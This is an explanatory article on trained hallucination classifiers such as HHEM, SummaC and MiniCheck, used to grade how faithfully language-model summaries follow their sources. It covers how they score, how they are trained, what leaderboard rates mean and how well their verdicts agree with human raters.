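# Trained hallucination classifiers as graders: agreement with human raters and known failure modes

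## How a trained hallucination classifier works and how it grades a model

A hallucination classifier is a model trained to assess whether a source document supports what a language model wrote from it, usually a summary or an answer to a question. It takes both texts as input and outputs a score or a label. Developers run such classifiers inside products to catch doubtful answers. Researchers and vendors run them on thousands of summaries to compute how often a language model adds unsupported material, then rank models by that rate. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model such as GPT-4 that is prompted to make the same assessment but not specially trained for it. Here, "judge" on its own means either kind.

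Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, gives an example in its announcement *HHEM 2.1*. A short source passage says that the film *Boyhood* was shot from 2002 to 2013 and follows Mason Evans Jr. from age six to eighteen as he grows up in Texas with divorced parents. The summary gets the plot right, but it credits Richard Linklater as director, and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as writers. The passage contains none of these credits. HHEM-2.1, a version of Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, gave the summary 0.2576 on a scale from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), which counts as a hallucination. The older HHEM-1.0-Open gave the same summary 0.9788.

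Linklater directed *Boyhood* and wrote it alone, so the opening sentence of the summary mixes true credits with a false one. The classifier should flag all of them because it grades faithfulness, which is whether the source document supports every claim in a text. Factual correctness is whether the claims are true of the world, regardless of what the source states. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the documentation for the open version HHEM-2.1-Open, shows the difference with a deliberately false source. Given the premise that the capital of France is Berlin, the statement that the capital is Paris scores 0.011 for faithfulness, even though it is true. A summary that repeated "Berlin" would be faithful but false.

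In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call a summary with added true information "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as an error, though some readers would not. A statement that is absent from the source but true, or acceptable to a reader, is often called a benign hallucination. Whether a judge should flag it depends on the purpose of the grading as much as on the text.

### From a pair of texts to a verdict

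The input is always a pair of texts, and their order affects the score. HHEM-2.1-Open puts them in a fixed template that begins "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?", with the source as premise and the model's text as hypothesis. The network returns one number for the label "hallucinated" and one for "consistent". The two are rescaled to sum to one, and the number for "consistent" is the score. If the source states that someone is in California, the claim that the person is in the United States scores 0.647. Swapping the two sentences lowers the score to 0.129, because someone in the United States is not necessarily in California.

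California is in the United States, so the source fully supports the claim, yet the pair scores only 0.647. The score reflects how strongly the network favours one label over the other, not the fraction of the text that the source supports. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60% of a summary is faithful.

A threshold, usually 0.5, then turns the score into a verdict. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives a simple example in which the source is one sentence about students who gather in a school library to study for their final exams. The claim that the students are preparing for an examination scores 0.98 and is labeled 1, supported. The claim that they are on vacation scores 0.007 and is labeled 0. Most classifiers' scores cluster near the two ends like this, so small shifts in the threshold change few verdicts. Some older systems are exceptions and agree with human labels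 much better when the threshold is tuned on each new dataset. *MiniCheck* still uses the midpoint of the score range, on the grounds that a grader should work on new material without such tuning.

Long sources complicate this. Many classifiers accept only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and even where a long document fits, a model that learned from short pairs may handle it badly. Laban and colleagues show the problem with a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Fed both texts whole, a competitive model gave a probability of 0.91 that the source supports the summary. They then scored every source sentence against every summary sentence:

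| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest score in each column belongs to the source sentence that best supports that summary sentence. The third summary sentence's highest score is only 0.04, which indicates that the source doesn't support it. The simpler version of SummaC averages the three maxima to give the summary a score of 0.67; without the third sentence, the score would be 0.985. Because a single outlier can distort a maximum, a second version replaces it with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores in the column.

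Because the sentence scores are averaged, a summary with a score of 0.67 passes at a threshold of 0.5, although one of its three sentences has no support. A rule that fails the summary when any sentence fails would flag it based on the same sentence scores.

Later classifiers still took the maximum score, but over larger pieces of the source. AlignScore, from 2023, splits the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words, and the largest model in *MiniCheck* uses chunks of about 500. For a claim *c* and chunks *D*₁, *D*₂, …, the score is the maximum over *j* of *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*), where *M* is the classifier. One supporting chunk is therefore enough for a high score, but the score can be wrong when the evidence for a claim is spread across several chunks.

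In response-wise grading, the classifier scores the entire summary or answer at once. In claim-wise grading, another program, usually a language model, first splits the text into separate claims. The classifier then scores each claim, and the text passes only if every claim passes. The *Boyhood* summary would be split into claims about the director, each writer, the setting and the parents. The claims about credits would fail individually, whereas a response-wise score of 0.2576 indicates that something is wrong but not which claim.

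Claim-wise grading takes more computation, roughly two to four times as much on the *MiniCheck* test data, where a typical sentence contains two to four claims. *MiniCheck* found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting sentences this way. Splitting can also strip a claim of its context. "He resigned in May" is hard to check without the sentence before it, so some systems rewrite each claim to stand alone. MiniCheck grades sentence by sentence, a compromise between the two methods. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers both ways, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to extract the claims, and reports noticeably different results for the same classifier.

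### Where the training data come from

Training a classifier requires many labeled pairs of source and text. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so most developers have started with cheaper data.

The oldest source of training data is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model labels a hypothesis sentence as entailed by a premise sentence, contradicted by it, or neither. Crowd workers have produced large NLI datasets. The task resembles checking a summary, but the pairs are mostly single sentences. Early attempts to apply NLI models directly to summaries reached 52% accuracy on a two-way choice, barely above guessing. Laban and colleagues blamed the mismatch in length, and their sentence-by-sentence table lets an NLI model work on text of the length it was trained on. According to *MiniCheck*, AlignScore's developers widened the training data, using 4.7 million examples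 from NLI, question answering, fact verification and summarisation to train a model of 355 million parameters. Vectara similarly trained HHEM-1.0 first on NLI data and then on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, existing datasets for fact verification and paraphrase detection.

A large language model can supply the labels instead. For *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) trained five summarisation models of different sizes, because weak and strong summarisers make different mistakes, and had them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not. This produced about 1.4 million labelled pairs, roughly a third of them inconsistent. FLAN-PaLM labelled about 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, and about 14% of the largest model's. Gekhman and colleagues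 then trained an 11-billion-parameter classifier on these pairs and NLI data. On their benchmark, it agreed with human labels better than FLAN-PaLM did. The training summaries contain errors that real models made, but the labels depend on FLAN-PaLM's judgement.

Synthetic errors are another way to address the shortage. Earlier systems made them by rule, for example by negating a sentence in a correct summary or swapping one name for another, which teaches a classifier to spot negations and swapped names. *MiniCheck* uses a subtler method that mostly changes the document and keeps the claim as it is.

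The first of its two procedures, called claim-to-document, starts from about 400 human-written claims from Wikipedia, such as that more than 5,000 migrants from a caravan had taken shelter in Tijuana's stadium, which has room for 3,000. GPT-3.5 splits each claim into its component facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, for example that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity. GPT-4 then writes a passage containing all of these sentences, and the passage and claim form a supported pair. For an unsupported pair, GPT-4 writes a new passage with one of the sentences left out. If the renovation is omitted, the passage no longer supports the capacity of 3,000. A further check discards passages that still support the claim in some other way, and it removed 53% of them. The last step pairs each passage with shorter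 claims made from subsets of the facts, so the same claim is supported by one passage and unsupported by another, and a classifier cannot do well by judging only whether the claim is plausible.

The second procedure, document-to-claim, starts with about 300 real news articles, because passages written by GPT-4 may not resemble the documents a classifier will later process. The researchers cut each article into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They then deleted sentences from each part, one at a time, and used GPT-4 to check which facts in the summary sentence still had support. They also tested each summary sentence against the other two parts of the article, where support is incomplete and harder to judge.

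The two procedures yielded only 14,000 examples, to which Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult NLI examples for two of their three models. They also checked a small sample of the labels by hand. The automatic labels matched those that three of them had settled by discussion for 80% of the claim-to-document pairs and 78% of the document-to-claim pairs. Individual annotators averaged 85% and 88%. About a fifth of the training labels are therefore wrong by this standard, though reasonable people differ on many of the disputed cases. For instance, one claim was that a couple had married in a town where the passage placed them only after their marriage.

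Finally, some classifiers are trained on real model responses labeled by humans. RAGTruth is a collection of answers and summaries by models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, in which annotators marked the unsupported parts. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, report that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training set, among other datasets; the remaining details are confidential. Such data contain errors that models really made, but they fit the classifier to the errors of one generation of models and the judgments of one group of annotators. Training on RAGTruth also makes its test set easier for HHEM than for a classifier that wasn't trained on the collection.

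*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) argues that a fixed generator of synthetic errors for training produces fixed patterns, which soon become easy for the classifier to detect. It trains the generator and the classifier together so that the errors keep getting harder. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) warns that training sets in which nearly every response contains a hallucination tend to make a classifier flag too much, and recommends data with about the same share of errors as the system will meet in use.

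### Sizes, costs and current versions

Trained hallucination classifiers are small compared with the models they grade. Most of the well-known ones have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, though TrueTeacher has 11 billion.

| Classifier | Year | Parameters | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 2023 | 184 million | NLI, then fact verification and paraphrase data |
| AlignScore (large) | 2023 | 355 million | 4.7 million examples from several tasks |
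| TrueTeacher | 2023 | 11 billion | Model-written summaries labelled by FLAN-PaLM, plus NLI |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 2024 | 770 million | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 NLI examples |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 2024 | 110 million | RAGTruth and undisclosed datasets |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 2024 | 7 billion | Synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B |

The main argument for small graders is cost. In *MiniCheck*, checking the roughly 13,000 test examples cost $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times the $0.24 it cost with the 770-million-parameter classifier. A single response can require many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and comparing each with five retrieved documents takes 130 to 205 calls to the judge. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of judges by the MiniCheck team, verifying a response with GPT-4 can easily cost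 ten times as much as writing it. Small graders are also faster. Vectara found that HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card with a 4,096-token source, while a method that checks each claim separately using GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds.

Those prices and models date from 2024, and both have changed since. *Hallucination Self-Play* still makes a weaker version of the argument, describing the strongest models as too expensive to prompt in routine deployment. Vectara also argues that classifiers are more stable. When it repeated published tests of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges with the same prompt, precision and recall came out nearly reversed, and it suspects that OpenAI had updated the models without announcing it. A classifier with downloadable weights stays the same until its user replaces it. Vectara sells a classifier, so it has an interest in the comparison, but a judge that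 changes would be a problem for anyone comparing hallucination rates across years.

People still download and run the systems in the table, but their designs are now mainly of historical interest. HHEM-2.3 is the commercial version behind Vectara's public leaderboard. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, it has a much longer usable context and supports 11 languages, whereas HHEM-2.1-Open handles only English. Newer research systems have also moved away from chunks. *Fast and Faithful* feeds the classifier the entire retrieved context and labels each token of the response, so the classifier outputs highlighted passages as well as a verdict. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, because its source documents often exceed the 8,192 tokens that modern encoder models accept. The fine-tuned model answers only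 "faithful" or "unfaithful", so it is a trained hallucination classifier even though it is not especially small.

### From verdicts to a hallucination rate

Vectara says it tests a language model by giving it a set of articles, each with an instruction to summarise the article using only the text provided. The HHEM classifier then scores each summary against its article, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the number of flagged summaries divided by the number of summaries the model produced, so refusals are excluded. For example, if a model summarises 950 of 1,000 articles and 57 of the summaries score below 0.5, its hallucination rate is 57/950, or 6%.

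In the resulting rate, a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one with five invented events, and a score of 0.49 counts the same as 0.01. No human labels are used at any stage. The rate summarizes the classifier's verdicts, so it equals the share of unfaithful summaries only if the classifier makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out.

It is also specific to one version of the classifier. In *Unable to repro Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results + Inconsistent behavior when running locally*, the Hugging Face user lema-balerion measured a rate of 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with HHEM-2.1-Open, while Vectara's leaderboard listed 5.4%. Vectara staff replied that the leaderboard ran on the closed HHEM-2.1, and that the open version may give slightly different results. Tamber and colleagues, however, name the open version as the leaderboard's judge, so an outsider trying to reproduce the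 older rankings cannot be sure which classifier to use.

### Measuring agreement with human labels

To check how reliable such a rate is, researchers run the classifier on texts that people have already labelled. In a hypothetical example, human raters label 20 of 100 summaries unsupported, meaning that each contains at least one claim the source does not support.

| Human label | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
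|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Supported | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of unsupported texts that the classifier passes, which is 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported texts that it flags, which is 4 of 80, or 5%. The classifier therefore flags 16 of the 100 texts, giving a hallucination rate of 16%, while the human figure is 20%.

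Plain accuracy is 88%, since 12 + 76 verdicts match the human labels, but a classifier that passes everything would score 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving the two classes equal weight. It is one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, here 1 − (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 77.5%. Passing everything gives a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, so balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for random guessing. The correction is needed in practice because the unsupported share ranges from 10% to 77% across the test sets that *MiniCheck* combines.

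Some papers report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the unsupported class, precision is the share of flags that are right (12 of 16, or 75%), and recall is the share of unsupported texts that the judge flags (12 of 20, or 60%), which is one minus the miss rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. F1 for the supported class is 0.93, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.80. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro-F1 changes with the proportion of unsupported texts even when the miss and false-alarm rates stay fixed, so figures from different datasets are hard to compare. Gekhman and colleagues use ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. It doesn't require a threshold.

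Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The human raters call 20% of the summaries unsupported and the classifier flags 16%. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, they would still match in 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 70.4% of cases. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement of 88% and divides the result by its maximum possible value, which gives (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

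When both raters are people, the same formula measures inter-annotator agreement. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing labels. The three researchers who checked the MiniCheck training data reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 on the claim-to-document pairs and 0.70 on the document-to-claim pairs before they discussed their differences.

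## Annotation studies: how far human raters agree on what is unsupported

Balanced accuracy, kappa and the other measures of agreement treat the human label as correct, so when the label is wrong, a classifier's correct verdict counts as an error. Some wrong labels are oversights. Others arise because raters disagree about what counts as supported, or because a dataset labels something other than faithfulness.

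### Expert raters on hard summaries

FaithBench is a set of human-labelled summaries on which most classifiers score barely above chance. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built it from passages in Vectara's leaderboard and ten language models' summaries of each passage. They wanted hard cases, so they ran five judges, including HHEM-2.1-Open and TrueTeacher, and kept a passage only if the judges disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries.

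Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect span of words in each summary. About half were graduate students and half were machine learning engineers. Their instructions were not to confuse "faithful" with "factual" and to give each span one of three labels. The examples below come from the preprint by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), also titled *FaithBench*.

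| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Whether it is a hallucination depends on whom you ask | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | Not in the source, but acceptable to a reader from general knowledge or reasoning | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Unwanted | Contradicts the source, or adds something neither supported nor factual | Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly |

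Even specialists find these labels hard to apply consistently. One source gives 77,984 confirmed cases in China and other countries as of 22 February 2020, without stating what they are cases of, and the summary adds that they are cases of "the disease". Another source lists the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the summary adds that it is one. The 77,984 cases were of COVID-19, so both additions are true and easy to infer, but the annotators labelled the first unwanted and the second benign.

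In a pilot on 30 summaries, annotators struggled with European sports terms, and some passages contradicted themselves. The team removed such passages, then gave each remaining summary to two annotators and usually a third. After further exclusions, 750 summaries of 75 passages remained.

Annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is no better than chance. They then discussed their differences but could keep any label they were still confident in. To compute alpha for whole summaries, Bao and colleagues used the most severe label each annotator had given in a summary. Alpha was 0.749 for the clear categories, consistent and unwanted. It was 0.679 for a three-way split into consistent, benign and unwanted, and 0.582 when benign counted as consistent and questionable was a separate class. The preprint, with 660 summaries, has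 nearly the same numbers (0.748, 0.679 and 0.58) but describes the middle one as a two-way split, with consistent and benign combined into one class and unwanted as the other, so it is uncertain what 0.679 measures.

These figures apparently describe agreement after discussion. Discussion catches oversights, so the final labels are probably better than any one annotator's, but it also makes the alphas higher than they would be for annotators working separately. Selecting hard cases lowers the alphas, because raters should agree more often on ordinary summaries.

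Results also depend heavily on which labels count as hallucinations. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's hallucination rate on these summaries is 48% if only unwanted spans count, and 83% if questionable and benign spans count too. When FaithBench scores classifiers, it treats questionable spans as unsupported and benign ones as supported. A classifier that applies the definition of faithfulness strictly and flags "Joe Biden" is therefore marked as raising a false alarm.

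In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that the FaithBench categories "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently, and they list annotation errors involving both. They discarded FaithBench's labels, kept many of its documents and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. Two annotators then labelled 2,044 sentences under a stricter scheme. It replaces "benign" with "Out-Dependent", a category for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. The annotator must cite a reliable web page for that knowledge.

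In one example, the document says that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters. Golf followers know that these mean the same thing. On average, about 8% of sentences fell into this category, where the verdict depends on how much outside knowledge a rater allows. By comparison, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were outright hallucinations. The scheme labels the two separately so that users of the data can decide whether to count sentences that rely on outside knowledge as faithful.

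### Rechecking published labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined labels that other researchers were already using. They sampled claims and source documents from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, the collection behind the MiniCheck team's leaderboard. A language model then removed about 42% of the candidates because nobody could check their claims as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". The final sample had 1,749 items, split almost evenly between supported and unsupported.

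Each item took about four minutes to check by hand, so the team used language models to find suspicious labels. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B) gave a verdict and their reasoning on every item. If at least one verdict contradicted the human label, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 items. Two of the paper's authors then read each one and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, then went back over many of the disagreements to correct slips.

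They judged that the published label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. The model was therefore right in 63% of the cases with a clear answer. That figure would be lower for disagreements in general, because the filter had selected for convincing reasoning.

Across the whole sample, 6.7% of the items were mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. The true shares may be higher, since nobody inspected the other 1,405 items. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying these percentages to the original datasets, which contain more vague claims and a different balance of labels.

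They sorted the ambiguous items into four kinds, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source describes a fashion photographer called only "Richardson"; the claim is about Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company deletes a tweet and calls it a joke that meant no offence; the claim is that it apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The source and the claim use different names, "United" and "Red Devils", for Manchester United |
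| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds; the claim is "around 198 pounds" |

Few readers would object to "around 198 pounds", but people can reasonably disagree about whether the company apologised, and more careful reading will not settle it. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also agreed less often on the ambiguous items, giving the same verdict on 69.2% of them compared with 85.3% of the rest.

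Seo and colleagues then made two datasets. ClearFacts has the corrected labels and leaves out the ambiguous items. GrayFacts contains only the ambiguous items, with their original labels. The team compared nine verifiers on both datasets, excluding the four models that had helped find the suspicious labels. The table gives macro-F1 and rank for six of the nine. MiniCheck-7B is the classifier listed earlier as Bespoke-MiniCheck, and the others are general language models prompted without examples.

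| Verifier | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 (2nd) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 (1st) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 (6th) |
| R1-Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 (7th) |
| R1-Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 (4th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 (3rd) |

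All nine scores rose after the cleaning, but MiniCheck's rose least, by 7.8 points compared with 12.7 for o1. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, but it is only half a point behind fourth, so its exact rank means little. Its change relative to o1 is larger, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 behind.

Seo and colleagues report that MiniCheck-7B was trained on NLI examples and synthetic pairs, not on these datasets. This makes it less likely that MiniCheck leads on the ambiguous items because it learned how the datasets' raters tend to decide doubtful cases. They suspect that the datasets differ in how they label such cases, and a classifier trained on the datasets could learn those differences.

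MiniCheck's lead over o1 can be explained more simply by how the GrayFacts items were selected. o1's macro-F1 of 9.4 is far worse than random guessing, so o1 must contradict the original label on nearly every ambiguous item. This is likely because an item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four general language models had contradicted its label, and o1 resembles those models more than MiniCheck does.

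A verifier's strictness also affects how often it matches the labels. o1 marked at least 80% of the items in each of the four kinds as supported, yet almost always disagreed with the label, so most of the labels must be "unsupported" and any stricter verifier would match more of them. MiniCheck marked only 56% of the items as supported, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in second place, marked 51% to 69%, depending on the kind. With nine worked examples in its prompt, even o1 marked only 53% to 60% as supported in the three largest groups. MiniCheck may have learned a strict standard from its NLI training, in which anything short of entailment counts as unsupported, but there is little sign that it learned patterns specific to particular datasets.

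The way labels were selected for inspection also makes the new ranking less reliable. If MiniCheck alone disagreed with a wrong label, nobody inspected that label. The cleaning could therefore correct errors that had lowered the scores of general language models, but not errors that had lowered only MiniCheck's score. Correcting the labels clearly changes the order of the verifiers, but fifth place probably understates MiniCheck's accuracy somewhat.

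### One bad sentence in a good summary

A summary counts as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it, but a rater who gives a single verdict on a long summary may go by the overall impression instead. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested for this in *Averaging Bias*, scoring each supported sentence 1 and each unsupported sentence 0. The minimum score represents the strict rule, and the mean represents the overall impression. With one unsupported sentence out of three, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67, as in the earlier SummaC example.

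Most of the datasets lack human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues used five open-weight language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to grade the sentences. They then tested whether the human verdict on the whole summary correlated better with the minimum or the mean of the sentence grades.

If the raters follow the strict rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the correlation with the minimum is exactly 1. The correlation with the mean is lower, but often not by much. For summaries of *M* sentences, each supported with probability *p* independently of the others, its square is

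*M* *p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1)).

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, this gives a correlation of about 0.95. The judge's mistakes can reverse a gap of 0.05, because one false flag lowers the minimum of a perfect three-sentence summary from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated, for each dataset, how many mistakes a judge can make before the comparison stops being informative. They estimated the judges' actual error rates by hand-labelling the sentences of 25 summaries per dataset.

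As a more direct check, they looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. One annotator then reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per dataset.

| Dataset | Summaries | Judges for which the mean fits better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences that the annotator found unsupported |
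|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the clearest result comes from HaluEval, whose summaries no human rater labelled. Its "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones on request. HaluEval therefore cannot show how people judge a whole summary from its individual sentences.

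In the hand-labelled sample from AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear, which left 28 for estimating the judges' error rates. For two of the five judges, the human labels in this dataset correlated best with the judge's highest sentence score, under which a summary passes if even one sentence is supported. Human raters don't grade that way, so the judges were probably flagging fragments that the raters had sensibly ignored.

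On AggreFact-CNN, the comparison is informative only if a judge errs on fewer than 17.5% of sentences. The estimated error rates are 12% to 16%, but their confidence intervals reach 22% to 26%, above the limit and contrary to the paper's main text. Some AggreFact-CNN labels also complicate the comparison because they come from raters who marked individual errors without giving an overall verdict.

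The manual check is more convincing. The annotator found 61 of the 78 flagged sentences unsupported. Some of the errors are serious, such as a summary that puts Barcelona six points clear when the source says the manager is six games from the title. Others are leftover web page text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which a rater might reasonably ignore.

Raters pass some summaries that contain unsupported sentences, but it is hard to tell why, because a rater who tolerates an error gives the same label as one who overlooks it. Overlooking errors would also produce a correlation with the mean, since a rater has more chances to notice an error in a summary that has many.

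The judges' instructions also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues told judges to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, and then looked only for unsupported sentences that raters had missed. Seo and colleagues used a more lenient prompt, which required only that the document strongly imply the claim, and most of the resulting corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In their AggreFact-CNN sample, the number of supported items rose from 47 to 62, while the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21. Published labels evidently contain errors in both directions, and each study was more likely to find one kind than the other.

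Similar problems appear within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 human-labelled sentences from the TofuEval and MSumBench datasets into roughly five claims each. The mean again fitted the labels better for all five judges on both datasets. The annotator checked 20 sentences that raters had passed but all five judges had faulted, and found a real error in 9 of them.

In one of the nine, raters had labelled as faithful a sentence stating that a resolution passed with unanimous support, although the source has only "the ayes have it". Seo and colleagues' sample contains nearly the same inference, from "motion carries" to a unanimous council vote, but it was labelled "unsupported", and the researchers upheld that label. A classifier that gives both sentences the same label will therefore disagree with one of the human labels.

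A classifier that fails a summary for one unsupported sentence will sometimes have a correct flag counted as a false alarm, while one that averages across sentences will match the label. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement with such labels measures how closely a classifier resembles the raters, not how well it applies the definition of faithfulness.

### Labels that measure factual correctness

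Labels can also accurately measure something other than what was intended. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) studies short factual questions that come with a brief reference answer. Researchers often label a model's answer automatically by comparing it with that reference, and the comparison can follow either of two rules. Let *a* be the model's answer and *R* the reference, with a label of 1 meaning hallucination. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference supports claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* that it contradicts *c*.

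- Faithfulness to the reference: the label is 1 if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c* in *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- Factual correctness: the label is 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is a specific checkable claim and is false. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose the question is what the capital of France is, and the reference is "Paris". "Lyon" fails under both rules, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. "Paris, on the Seine" fails only under the faithfulness rule, because it adds a fact that is true but not in the reference.

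Three small open models each answered the same 300 questions, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them (kappa = 0.81).

Valjakka and colleagues then tested an 11-billion-parameter NLI model that applies the faithfulness rule, flagging any answer that the reference does not entail. In total, it wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinations. False alarms made up 98.3% to 99.4% of its errors, depending on which model had written the answers. Its kappa with the human labels was at most 0.05.

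Changing the instructions had the same effect on language models. GPT-5.4's kappa on answers from Mistral-7B was 0.02 with a prompt based on faithfulness and 0.62 with one based on factual correctness.

These results are not evidence against grading summaries for faithfulness. The NLI model was grading faithfulness, and its "errors" are errors only by the other rule. When the reference is a single word, almost any full sentence adds something, so a strict judge flags nearly everything. A summary has a whole document as its reference and is supposed to use nothing else, so the judge should flag additions. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. They collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their results cannot show how accurately the NLI model grades it.

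The mismatch matters for classifiers like HHEM when the test labels partly reflect factual correctness, as FaithBench's do. Its scoring counts additions as supported if they are true.

### How high agreement could go

Human raters make mistakes, so even a flawless classifier would disagree with some of their labels. It could still agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, because two raters are two sources of error instead of one. Suppose each rater mislabels a share *e* of the items, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². A flawless classifier agrees with either rater with probability 1 − *e*.

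Valjakka and colleagues' annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, which puts *e* at about 5%, so a flawless judge of factual correctness would match one annotator's labels about 95% of the time. FaithBench's alpha of 0.749 would correspond to about 87% agreement between raters if the two classes were equally common, and a flawless classifier would then match the labels about 93% of the time. That estimate leaves out the questionable and benign cases and relies on agreement measured after discussion. For the worst alpha in the first round, which was 0, the same formula gives a 50% match because such labels carry no information.

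Seo and colleagues' recheck, which found 6.7% of labels wrong and 9.1% ambiguous, gives a separate estimate. A flawless classifier would match at most 93.3% of the labels if it agreed with all the ambiguous ones, about 89% if it agreed with half of them, and about 84% if it agreed with none. Undetected label errors would lower all three figures.

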